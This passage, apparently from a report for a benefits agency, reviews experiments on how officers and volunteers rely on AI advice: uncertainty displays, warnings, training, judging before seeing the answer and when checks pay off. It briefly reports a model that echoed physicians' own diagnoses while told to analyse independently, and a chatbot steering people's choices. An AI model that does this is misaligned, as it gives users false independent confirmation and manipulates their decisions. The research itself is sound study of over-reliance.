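At these rates, a first-person hedge improves decisions only if the answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 57%. These thresholds are rough, but they show why a system that is usually right should not hedge every answer.

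### Scores, reasoning steps and red words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 online volunteers, none of whom had medical jobs, eight hard yes/no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. The volunteers could open the links in an answer or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with words shaded red according to how improbable they were.

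| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Scored reasoning steps | 66.9% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading the uncertain words raised people's agreement with the AI by about six points, whether its answers were right or wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. In a paragraph with three red words and fifty plain ones, a reader may assume the plain ones are safe. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

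Showing the scored reasoning steps did not change agreement, but people checked outside sources less. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They seem to have treated the diagram as a check in itself, although the model had generated both the arguments and the scores. Officers in a benefits office might study the diagram without opening the employer's letter.

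No display reliably changed accuracy. The researchers deliberately left the scores uncorrected, as they would be in many products, so better scores might have helped more. The displays also differed in level of detail, appearance and the source of their numbers (the shading used word probabilities and the other two used the model's own figures), so the experiment cannot show which difference people were responding to.

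### A disclaimer, highlighted words and an implied answer

Bo and colleagues used the law school questions and jars of beans described earlier to compare three changes to GPT-4o's advice. About 100 people saw each version. The first added a disclaimer at the end, telling people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. The second highlighted words in pink if their probability was below about 61%, and in red if it was below about 37%. The third, the implied answer, gave the reasoning but left people to work out which option it supported.

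| Law school questions | Followed helpful advice | Resisted unhelpful advice | Ratio of helpful to unhelpful advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and the implied answer significantly reduced over-reliance, but people also seemed to follow less of the helpful advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), and this result may be a fluke because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them. On the bean-counting task, nothing improved the ratio. With the implied answer, people had to finish the calculation themselves, and the share who moved towards helpful advice at all fell from 91% to 67%.

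When a system is usually right, highlighting can make people's decisions worse even though it reduces over-reliance. Suppose the advice is worth following in four out of five disagreements. At the rates in the table, people would then make the right choice in 62% of disagreements with plain advice, 54% with highlighting and 68% with the disclaimer.

Highlighting improbable words made people rely less on advice in Bo and colleagues' experiment but agree with it more in the medical experiment. The tasks may explain the difference, because people can check a law school answer against the question itself but cannot check a medical fact that way. Bo and colleagues also had people answer first, so they had their own answer to fall back on. A designer cannot assume that highlighting will make officers more careful.

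On the law school questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. An agency that chooses a new display by asking its officers whether it makes them feel surer could therefore choose a harmful one.

### Warnings that go beyond "AI can make mistakes"

Most chatbots carry a short standing warning. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared that warning with a fuller account of the risks of using language models for health information. Of the 500 American volunteers, 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes". The others read cards, each with a named risk, an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the AI's response. Some sets of cards focused on health risks, and some added cards on how language models work.

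The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, a moderate effect (0.45 standard deviations). The health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model, though. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 with the short warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Only people who did well on a two-question test of AI knowledge seemed to gain confidence from the cards. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

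The study did not measure reliance, so the drop in trust may not have changed anyone's decisions. The comments are probably the most useful result for an agency. An officer told to "Check important information" has to work out what to check, so a specific instruction such as "Compare the leaving date with the employer's letter" is easier to follow. An agency can write instructions this specific because its tool does one job and has known weak points.

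### Numbers, words and colours

Numbers are precise, but Kim and colleagues cite research in which people, including experts, often misread probabilities and error bars and found words more intuitive. Words are vaguer, though, so one officer may take "fairly sure" to mean 60% and another 90%.

A count of past cases may suit readers who are uneasy with probability. Health communicators often use "3 in 10 people" instead of "a 30% risk", for example. Zhou and colleagues doubt that anyone can give reliable figures like this for a general chatbot, because people can ask it about anything. Past cases are easier to count for a benefits tool, which answers the same few questions about similar files. Its screen could show "In our last test, 7 of 10 answers like this were right". This wording also makes clear that the figure comes from the agency's test rather than from the model. Several participants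 in Villavicencio and colleagues' study complained that they did not understand where the scores came from.

If an agency prefers words to numbers, it should use two or three fixed phrases and tie each to a tested range of accuracy. Otherwise the model will produce its own wording, and readers are likely to follow that wording whether or not it is accurate, as Steyvers and colleagues' volunteers did.

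Colours are quick to read but give the least information. The officer cannot tell from a red word whether the fact, the spelling or the choice of synonym is in doubt, and some readers cannot distinguish red from green. Colour is safer alongside a phrase or a count than on its own.

A longer explanation of the uncertainty may not help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty did not change their confidence or how much they felt they relied on the AI.

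These comparisons are indirect because none of the experiments directly compared a number, a phrase and a colour that conveyed the same information. The four main experiments tested online volunteers, so an agency has to find out for itself which form its officers understand. A simple way is to show them a display and ask, "Out of ten answers marked like this, how many would you expect to be wrong?"

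### What to decide and test before release

The designer first has to decide when the display should tell an officer to check the file. That depends on the consequences of an error as much as on the score. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and reliably catches a wrong answer, while an uncaught error leads to five hours of appeals and corrections. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 5%, so even an answer that is 90% likely to be right needs a check. For a minor decision, where an error takes half an hour to correct, the threshold rises to 50%. Once the agency has set the threshold, the screen may not need to show a score. It can instead name the fact to check in each file where the chance of an error is above the threshold.

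If the confidence scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones on the agency's own cases, the designer should leave them out. A general reminder to check answers may help, but a precise score that doesn't indicate whether an answer is right will mislead people who take it seriously.

If the scores pass, the agency can compare three screens on closed claims. The first shows only the answer, the second adds the real uncertainty display, and the third adds the same display with the scores shuffled between files. The third screen is needed because any sign of doubt may make people more cautious, as the random hedges did in the 2024 experiment. If officers do just as well with shuffled scores, they are not using the information in the real ones. The agency should tell the officers about the shuffling afterwards.

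The test should record how often officers follow right and wrong answers, whether they open the file, and how long they take. It takes nearly 400 judgements of wrong answers per screen to detect a fall in acceptance from 60% to 50%, but fewer than 100 to detect a fall to 40%. A small office can therefore detect only large effects.

The agency should count wrong answers with high scores separately, because the display gives officers a reason to accept them. It should also repeat the test after a few weeks of use. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes, and their participants saw it on only four questions.

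## Training decision-makers

A screen that flags doubtful answers helps only if officers know how to respond, so agencies that buy an AI system often buy a training course too. The word "training" covers four different activities.

| Training | Example for a benefits officer | How it could improve reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about how AI works | "The system draws each answer partly by chance" | The officer stops treating one answer as a fact the system has looked up |
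| Warnings about errors | "The system makes mistakes, so be careful" | The officer checks more often |
| Practice on cases with feedback | Deciding ten closed claims and learning the right decision after each | The officer sees which habits lead to mistakes |
| Lessons on where a particular system fails | "It often applies the old filing deadline" | The officer knows which answers to check |

Many studies of AI courses measure what people know afterwards or how much they trust AI. An agency needs to know whether its officers accept fewer wrong answers from AI after a course and whether they also reject more right ones.

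### Facts about how AI works

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that people who don't understand how a system works have no principled basis for deciding when to rely on it. For example, an officer who thinks the system looks up answers in a rulebook has no reason to ask the same question twice. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment, and other researchers' experiments give the argument mixed support.

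Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One was a general introduction to ChatGPT, and the other also explained how it works, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The students then saw eight mathematical puzzles with answers from GPT-4o, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

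| Text | Students | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 17 | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| With added facts, limitations and tips | 19 | 48.7% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in rejected right answers was statistically significant. At these rates, if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the longer text would help only with a system that is right less than about 29% of the time. The groups were small, so the real effects could be quite different. The researchers also excluded five students who read the longer text in under 30 seconds, but an agency assessing the text would need to include officers who skim it.

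Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they were not clearly better at spotting its errors. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer 69 times, but then picked the right one from four options only 22 times. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text did reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

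Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had 141 online volunteers spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose the better of two replies, while a score showed their progress. Another 133 volunteers watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without a specific cause, or recommended hotels. Participants did not donate or spend real money.

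The role-players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points out of 7 in both groups. The role-players also had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot steered them toward (95% confidence interval 1% to 66%). Neither literacy nor trust scores explained this difference.

The role-play therefore changed behaviour as well as knowledge. The chatbot persuaded fewer role-players in all three situations, including the charity appeal and the hotel booking. But people who resist persuasion do not necessarily rely on AI appropriately. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the role-play may have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether legitimate or manipulative. An officer with that general resistance might reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

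Fan and colleagues also point out that researchers typically evaluate AI literacy tools only by asking people how literate they are. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, instead studied how lessons about machine learning affect reliance. An agency should ask its training supplier for results showing how the training affects reliance.

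### Warnings about errors

A general warning gives people a reason to doubt every answer without identifying the wrong ones. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an article from the German research centre TRR 318, describes an experiment by Peters and Scharlau that tested such warnings. Participants classified images using AI advice, which the researchers deliberately made worse as the experiment went on. The warnings did not improve participants' performance and tended to make it worse.

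Specific warnings look more promising. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that a short written warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. The warning described when the system was likely to fail, so people could apply it selectively.

Warnings can also affect which questions people are willing to ask an AI system. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education an animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions. Compared with a control group, they became less willing to ask it higher-risk questions but no less willing to ask lower-risk ones, and their trust in ChatGPT fell. The trial measured intentions, so it does not show whether people would judge the answers any better. A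 benefits office could still use this approach to teach officers which questions not to ask the system, such as whether a claimant is lying.

### Practice on cases with feedback

Feedback lets people see the results of their decisions. It helped a great deal in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where each assistant was either always right or always wrong. But it was not enough to make explanations useful in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. Feedback probably works best when the system's errors follow a pattern people can recognise.

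A two-hour school workshop changed how pupils used a chatbot. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils in grades 8 and 9, 76 of whom attended the workshop. Those who attended learned how language models work and fail, then practised in small groups. Each group predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

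Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that half of these prompts left out important information.

| | Attended the workshop | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested prompt when it was incomplete | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
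| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop barely changed pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI, and questionnaire scores did not predict how well pupils did on the science problems. A school that judged the workshop by the questionnaire would have missed its effect. But the researchers assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The results are also more relevant to teaching pupils to ask good questions than to teaching them to decide which answers to accept.

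An exercise for medical students comes closer to an officer's work. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

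Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy worsened both rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had helped. All the students had heard the lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether the lecture affected how they relied on the AI. Hayden and colleagues suggest following such practice with a discussion in which teachers show each student where the AI helped or misled them.

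When answers vary, feedback on a single run can mislead trainees about how reliable the system is. Suppose the system is right in only 60% of runs on claims about unpaid wages, and an officer practises on three such claims. There is a 22% chance that all three answers will be right, and the officer may then conclude that the system handles these claims well. On claims where it is right in 95% of runs, there is a 14% chance that at least one of three answers will be wrong, which could lead the officer to distrust answers that are usually right. The trainer can reduce this problem by showing the results of all the stored runs, for example "The system was right in 12 of 20 runs on this claim."

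### Lessons on where a particular system fails

People may not work out a system's weaknesses from examples alone. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested this with 150 crowdworkers and a simulated AI that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Workers could answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it.

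Fifty workers first went through nine teaching examples. They answered each one, learned whether they and the AI were right, saw two related examples that showed where the lesson applied, and wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. Another 50 had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The rest had a different form of teaching. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the right answer.

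| | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions the workers answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions the workers left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

The teaching had mixed effects on reliance. Taught workers were better at recognising when to answer for themselves, but they more often handed over questions that the AI got wrong. They could not see the AI's answers during the test, which may partly explain those mistakes. Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote down the right lessons, such as that the AI was good at one topic and bad at another. These 25 averaged 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the other taught workers, although they may have been more able to begin with.

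Mozannar and a different team then supplied ready-made lessons in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023). An algorithm searched earlier decisions for groups of cases where people should have relied on the AI more or less than they did, and a language model described each group in words, for example as driving at night on a clear, uncongested highway. In each lesson, learners tried an example, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description, a recommendation, and the accuracy of people and the AI on such cases. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

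About 50 online volunteers in each group looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. With the AI's help, volunteers who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had not, a statistically significant difference. The AI alone scored 79.0%, so the lessons helped people do better than it did. Trained volunteers also pressed the "Use AI" button more often (25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5%), so their improvement did not come from a general distrust of the AI.

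Similar lessons made no difference on multiple-choice exam questions, where accuracy was 74.4% with them and 75.0% without. The difference between the tasks may explain the contrast. People and the AI were about equally good at finding traffic lights, so knowing when to use each could help a lot. On the exam questions, GPT-3.5 was about 20 percentage points more accurate than unaided people, so they had fewer good opportunities to overrule it. Such lessons will probably help an agency less if its system is much more accurate than its officers.

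People also need to understand the reasons for a rule. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials based on the features that a model used to tell deceptive texts from genuine ones. Participants found the tutorials useful but did not understand why the features counted as deceptive. A benefits officer is more likely to understand and remember an explanation such as "The system misses the new deadline because the law changed after its training" than a list of words associated with errors.

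Puppart and Aru recommend teaching a system's strengths as well as its weaknesses. The benefits office might teach its decision-makers that the system is right on 19 of 20 claims with a signed employer's letter, but only 3 of 10 that depend on the new deadline. The agency can take such figures from its repeated-run test.

### What the Lahore trials leave out

The largest reported gain in this area comes from a trial in Pakistan. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 physicians, 58 of whom finished. They had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases, and a randomly chosen half could consult a language model as well as their usual resources. Physicians with access scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95%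 confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

This result does not isolate the effect of training, because the researchers randomised only access to the model and had no untrained group for comparison. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), states that every participating doctor would complete at least ten hours of training on ChatGPT-4o. The Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), where the lead researcher works, gives the figure as 20 hours.

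| | Usual resources only | Usual resources and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained physicians | 42.6% | 71.4% |
| Untrained physicians | Not tested | Not tested |

The trial paper concludes that its result underscores "the critical need for AI education", but the trial cannot show this because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. They might have gained just as much from access, in which case the course added nothing to the gain, or only five points, in which case the course might have been responsible for most of it. The later Lahore trial of wrong advice, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, has the same limit, because everyone in it was trained.

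Comparing trials does not solve the problem. Cusacovich and colleagues mention research suggesting that language models help more when users also get AI-literacy training. Goh and colleagues' American trial, which included no such training, found a difference of only two points. But its physicians already scored 74% without the model, so they had much less room to improve than the Lahore physicians. The two trials also used different models.

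Even after training, the Lahore physicians did not get the full benefit of the model, which scored 11.5 points higher on its own than the physicians who could consult it. Yet according to LUMS, physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Professor Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seems to have missed. Such cases would be good for teaching users where the system fails.

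An agency can make the missing comparison with its own staff by randomly assigning half of its officers to take the course this month and the others next month, then testing everyone before the second group starts. All the officers have the system, so any difference beyond chance comes from the course.

### Exercises in which people ask again

Several educators have designed exercises that show people how answers vary. *Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) adapts Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies a secret object by asking yes/no questions. The software tells a language model that it is thinking of an object but never specifies one. After players finish a normal game, they get a button that repeats an earlier question with the same conversation before it.

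In one game, the model had established that the object was man-made. When asked whether the object was relatively small, the model answered "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. The original game continued from a "yes" and ended with a lamp. When the same conversation continued from one of the "no" answers, it led to a car.

In workshops, teachers asked how the model chose its object at the start of the game, which showed they had assumed it chose one. Students asked why a model that varies so much in the game still answers physics exercises consistently. Tufino attributes this to well-defined exercises constraining the answer much more tightly. An officer can apply the same idea to a file, since missing facts leave the system more room to vary. Tufino did not measure whether players relied on AI differently afterwards.

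In *Probing the Stochastic Machine*, Zheng (2026) proposes a simpler exercise called "ask it twice". Students ask a chatbot for a short joke about dogs, repeat the request in a new conversation and discuss why the jokes differ. For law students and other professionals, Zheng suggests comparing answers across prompts or model versions. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) proposes asking the same question in a leading form and a balanced form, then comparing the answers. Neither paper tests its exercise.

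Some guides go further and advise people to take the majority answer. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, gave nine models sections from different papers and asked how they were connected. The best answer was that they did not belong together. Six of the nine models gave this answer in the majority of five runs, but the other three did not. The example would work well in a class because it shows that asking again can help but does not always reveal the problem.

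None of this research shows that asking an AI system the same question again teaches people to rely on AI more appropriately. The exercise could do harm if officers lose confidence in the whole system when its answers change, or treat matching answers as proof that the answer is correct.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments tested people in the same session as the training. Clerc and colleagues waited two days, the longest clear gap between training and testing in these studies. It is therefore unknown whether a morning's course would still affect officers' decisions a month later.

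*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a four-week study, gives some reason for doubt. It measured how well people recognised false information before, during and after talking to an AI chatbot. They did much better with the chatbot's help, but their unaided accuracy after the conversations declined steadily over the four weeks. The chatbot was correcting beliefs rather than teaching a course, so the result may not apply to training. Still, it shows why an agency should test officers without the trainer's hints and retest them later.

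### A half-day session for the benefits office

The session below is for twelve officers and takes three and a half hours, including a 15-minute break. The trainer uses closed claims with known outcomes, each with at least 20 stored runs. In the table, "tested" means that researchers have used the method to measure people's decisions, and "partly tested" means that they have tried something similar with mixed or incomplete results. Nobody has tested the session as a whole.

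| Part | Minutes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starting test | 25 | Tested as a measure of reliance |
| Rerun exercise | 40 | Untested for its effect on reliance |
| Leading and balanced questions | 15 | Untested |
| Practice with right and wrong answers, with feedback | 50 | Partly tested |
| Lessons on where this system fails | 30 | Partly tested, with a benefit on one of two tasks |
| Final test | 25 | Tested as a measure of reliance |
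| Discussion of each officer's results | 10 | Untested |

**Rerun exercise.** The trainer chooses three claims. The system answers "yes" to the first in about 80% of runs. Nearly all runs agree on the other two, but the shared answer is right for the second and wrong for the third. Officers run each claim once and write down their decision, committing themselves before they see any variation, much like Tufino's players. They then run each claim four more times in new conversations.

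An officer who runs the first claim five times has about a one in three chance of seeing no disagreement, so the group should pool its answers. About twelve of the group's 60 runs of that claim will give "no". Before revealing the outcomes, the trainer asks which of the three claims the officers would accept without opening the file. Many will probably choose the two claims on which the runs agreed, and then learn that one of those answers was wrong. The exercise includes a claim with consistently right answers so that officers don't conclude that the system is useless.

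Half of the officers ask the AI system a leading question, "Is there any reason to refuse this claim?" The others ask a balanced one, "Does this claimant qualify, and what in the file counts for and against?" The trainer should compare several runs of each question, because a difference between two single answers could be due to chance.

**Practice with feedback.** Each officer works through ten claims at about five minutes each. For each claim, they decide alone, read the system's answer and make a final decision. They then see the right decision, the passage in the file that supports it and how many of the stored runs were right. Half of the system's answers are wrong, to give officers enough errors to learn from. The trainer should tell officers this and give the real error rate, or they may leave thinking the system is wrong half the time.

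The trainer presents three of the system's weaknesses and two of its strengths, all found in the agency's own test. In each lesson, officers first decide a claim, then get feedback and a written rule with its accuracy figure. The trainer supplies the rule because half of the crowdworkers who had to write their own got it wrong. Officers then see a similar claim to which the rule doesn't apply, such as one filed before the deadline changed. They finish by repeating any lesson they got wrong, as in the traffic-light experiment.

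**Starting and final tests.** Each test has six new claims, of which the system answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Officers get no feedback until both tests are over. The agency prepares two sets of claims and gives each set first to half of the officers, so that a difference in difficulty does not look like progress. Some claims should involve the weaknesses covered in the lessons and others should not. The agency scores both tests with the two reliance ratios described earlier. If officers reject more wrong answers but also many more right ones, the session may only have made them suspicious of the system.

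Twelve officers give only 36 judgements of wrong answers per test, so the measured share of wrong answers they accept could be off by about 16 percentage points either way. After six sessions with different officers, the agency could estimate the change between the two tests to within about 9 points, or somewhat less precisely if some officers are consistently more careful than others. It should also compare trained officers with those still waiting for the course, because people may improve just by taking a similar test twice. A third test four weeks later, with new claims and no reminder of the lessons, would show whether the officers need a refresher.

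## Arranging the order of judgement, advice and checking

Officers forget their training, and busy ones may not apply it, so an agency can also protect decisions by setting when officers see the system's answer and what they check it against. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this approach on AI agents that carry out social science research. In a loosely organised version, 72% of attempts contained a critical failure. With the same model, this fell to 16% when ordinary software handled the data and calculations and people had to make three decisions during the work. The experiment covered 280 attempts, and it assessed the research but did not measure people's attention. A benefits office could copy part of this design by using ordinary software to check whether a claim met the deadline.

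### Deciding before seeing the answer

The simplest change is to have officers record their own decision before the system's answer appears. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers at one Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. An answer was right only if both choices matched an expert panel's. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

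Yan randomly assigned 80 people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, 80 to see the advice first, and 80 to work without AI. Half of the advice was right and half was misleading. Yan excluded 12 people who failed an attention check and 10 who finished in under eight minutes, leaving 218.

| | Right despite misleading advice | Copied the misleading plan and reason | Right with good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
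| Own judgement first (72 people) | 53.5% | 25.8% | 65.2% |
| Advice first (76 people) | 37.3% | 46.8% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, judging first nearly doubled the odds of a right answer compared with seeing the advice first (odds ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). The ratio was still 1.81 with everyone in the two AI groups included, so the exclusions do not explain the difference. People who judged first did about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw the misleading advice first did worse.

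With good advice, the two orders did not differ significantly (odds ratio 0.82, 0.60 to 1.13), but the interval doesn't rule out a real loss from judging first. On the raw percentages, judging first raises accuracy by 16 percentage points when the system is wrong and lowers it by one when the system is right, so it improves overall accuracy if the system is wrong more than about 6% of the time. Yan's adjusted estimate implies a loss of four or five points on good advice, which would raise that threshold to about 22%. An office whose system is right 90% of the time therefore can't assume that judging first will improve its decisions overall.

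The study has other limits. Yan did not preregister the analysis, everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, and one panel reviewed both the answer key and the advice. The procedures differed in more than their order, since only the advice-first group got a prompt to reread the scenario before finishing. Choosing from four options is also much easier to control than making decisions in a real classroom.

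### Other steps that make people think

Judging first is one form of cognitive forcing, adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Checklists and diagnostic pauses do this in medicine. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three such steps with AI advice. Their 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

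When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose its ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people given a forcing step. Forcing steps also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% among people who had no AI. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another.

Forcing did not improve overall accuracy across the meals (57% with it, 56% without). Together with the results for wrong advice, these averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% without forcing to 67% with it. This drop is close to the one implied by Yan's adjusted estimate, although neither figure is precise.

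The forcing designs mostly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy mental effort. Their over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be chance. The people who gained most also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the immediate ones. Across the whole experiment, people resisted wrong advice best in the designs they trusted and liked least, so an agency that relies on a satisfaction survey might remove the step that helps. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

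The type of step matters, and newer results are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. Some people identified the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. None of the exercises significantly reduced over-reliance compared with no exercise.

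The assumptions exercise had the best raw results, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, it was associated with less than half the odds of an accurate judgement compared with no exercise (odds ratio 0.45). These conflicting results give an agency little reason to buy such a feature. Participants found both exercises together most helpful, although the combination did not produce the most accurate judgements. Extra prompts can also do harm. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites research in which forcing steps made automation bias worse, and mentions physicians' "alert fatigue".

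### Keeping the two judgements separate

If a system is better than its users, seeing its answer first may do little harm. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 American physicians and a customised GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when they judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the trial is compatible with Yan's finding about misleading advice.

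In the trial, physicians who judged first pasted their diagnoses into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently, but its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A benefits officer should therefore record the first decision where the system cannot read it. Otherwise the system may repeat the officer's view, which will look like independent confirmation.

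Judging first may protect people only while the procedure is in place. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which 552 American adults practised judging health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some saw the evidence first, and some practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI answers. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and the estimate slightly favoured the answer-first group. Yan's follow-up after two weeks, also without AI, was inconclusive. An agency that wants officers to judge first should build the step into the software and keep it there.

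### When a check is worth its cost

The checking thresholds given earlier for uncertainty displays follow a general rule: officers should check if the chance of an error multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of checking. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for readers deciding whether to verify an AI's answer. If *p* is the chance of an error, *D* the damage it does and *c* the cost of a check that catches every error, then checking beats trusting when:

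p > c / D

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and an error leads to 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, of appeals and corrections. Checking saves time on average if the error rate is above 10/1,200, or about 0.8%. The calculation should also include the harm to the claimant, who may go weeks without money, and this lowers the threshold further.

Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only a share *d* of them, the threshold becomes c / (d × D).

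| Errors that the 10-minute check catches | Check if the error rate is above |
|---|---|
| All | 0.8% |
| Half | 1.7% |
| One in five | 4.2% |
| One in twenty | 16.7% |

A check can also lead officers to overturn right answers. If they overturn 1% of right answers and each reversal wastes another 20 hours, even a check that catches every error saves time only when the error rate is above about 1.8%.

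When an answer is unlikely to be right, it is also better to ignore it than to check it. If a right answer saves the officer 25 minutes and each check takes 10, consulting the system saves time on average only if more than 40% of its answers are right.

An office with several possible checks should compare what each one adds. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) shows that, in a chain of AI agents, a stronger check is worthwhile if it uses fewer extra resources than would be lost to the extra errors it prevents. Suppose a two-minute look at one letter catches 30% of errors, a 10-minute review of the file catches 80%, and each missed error loses 20 hours. The quick look is then worthwhile above an error rate of about 0.6%, and the extra eight minutes are worthwhile above about 1.3%. In the same model, a check removes only errors already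 made, so checking the system's summary of a file will not catch a mistake that the system later makes in the refusal letter.

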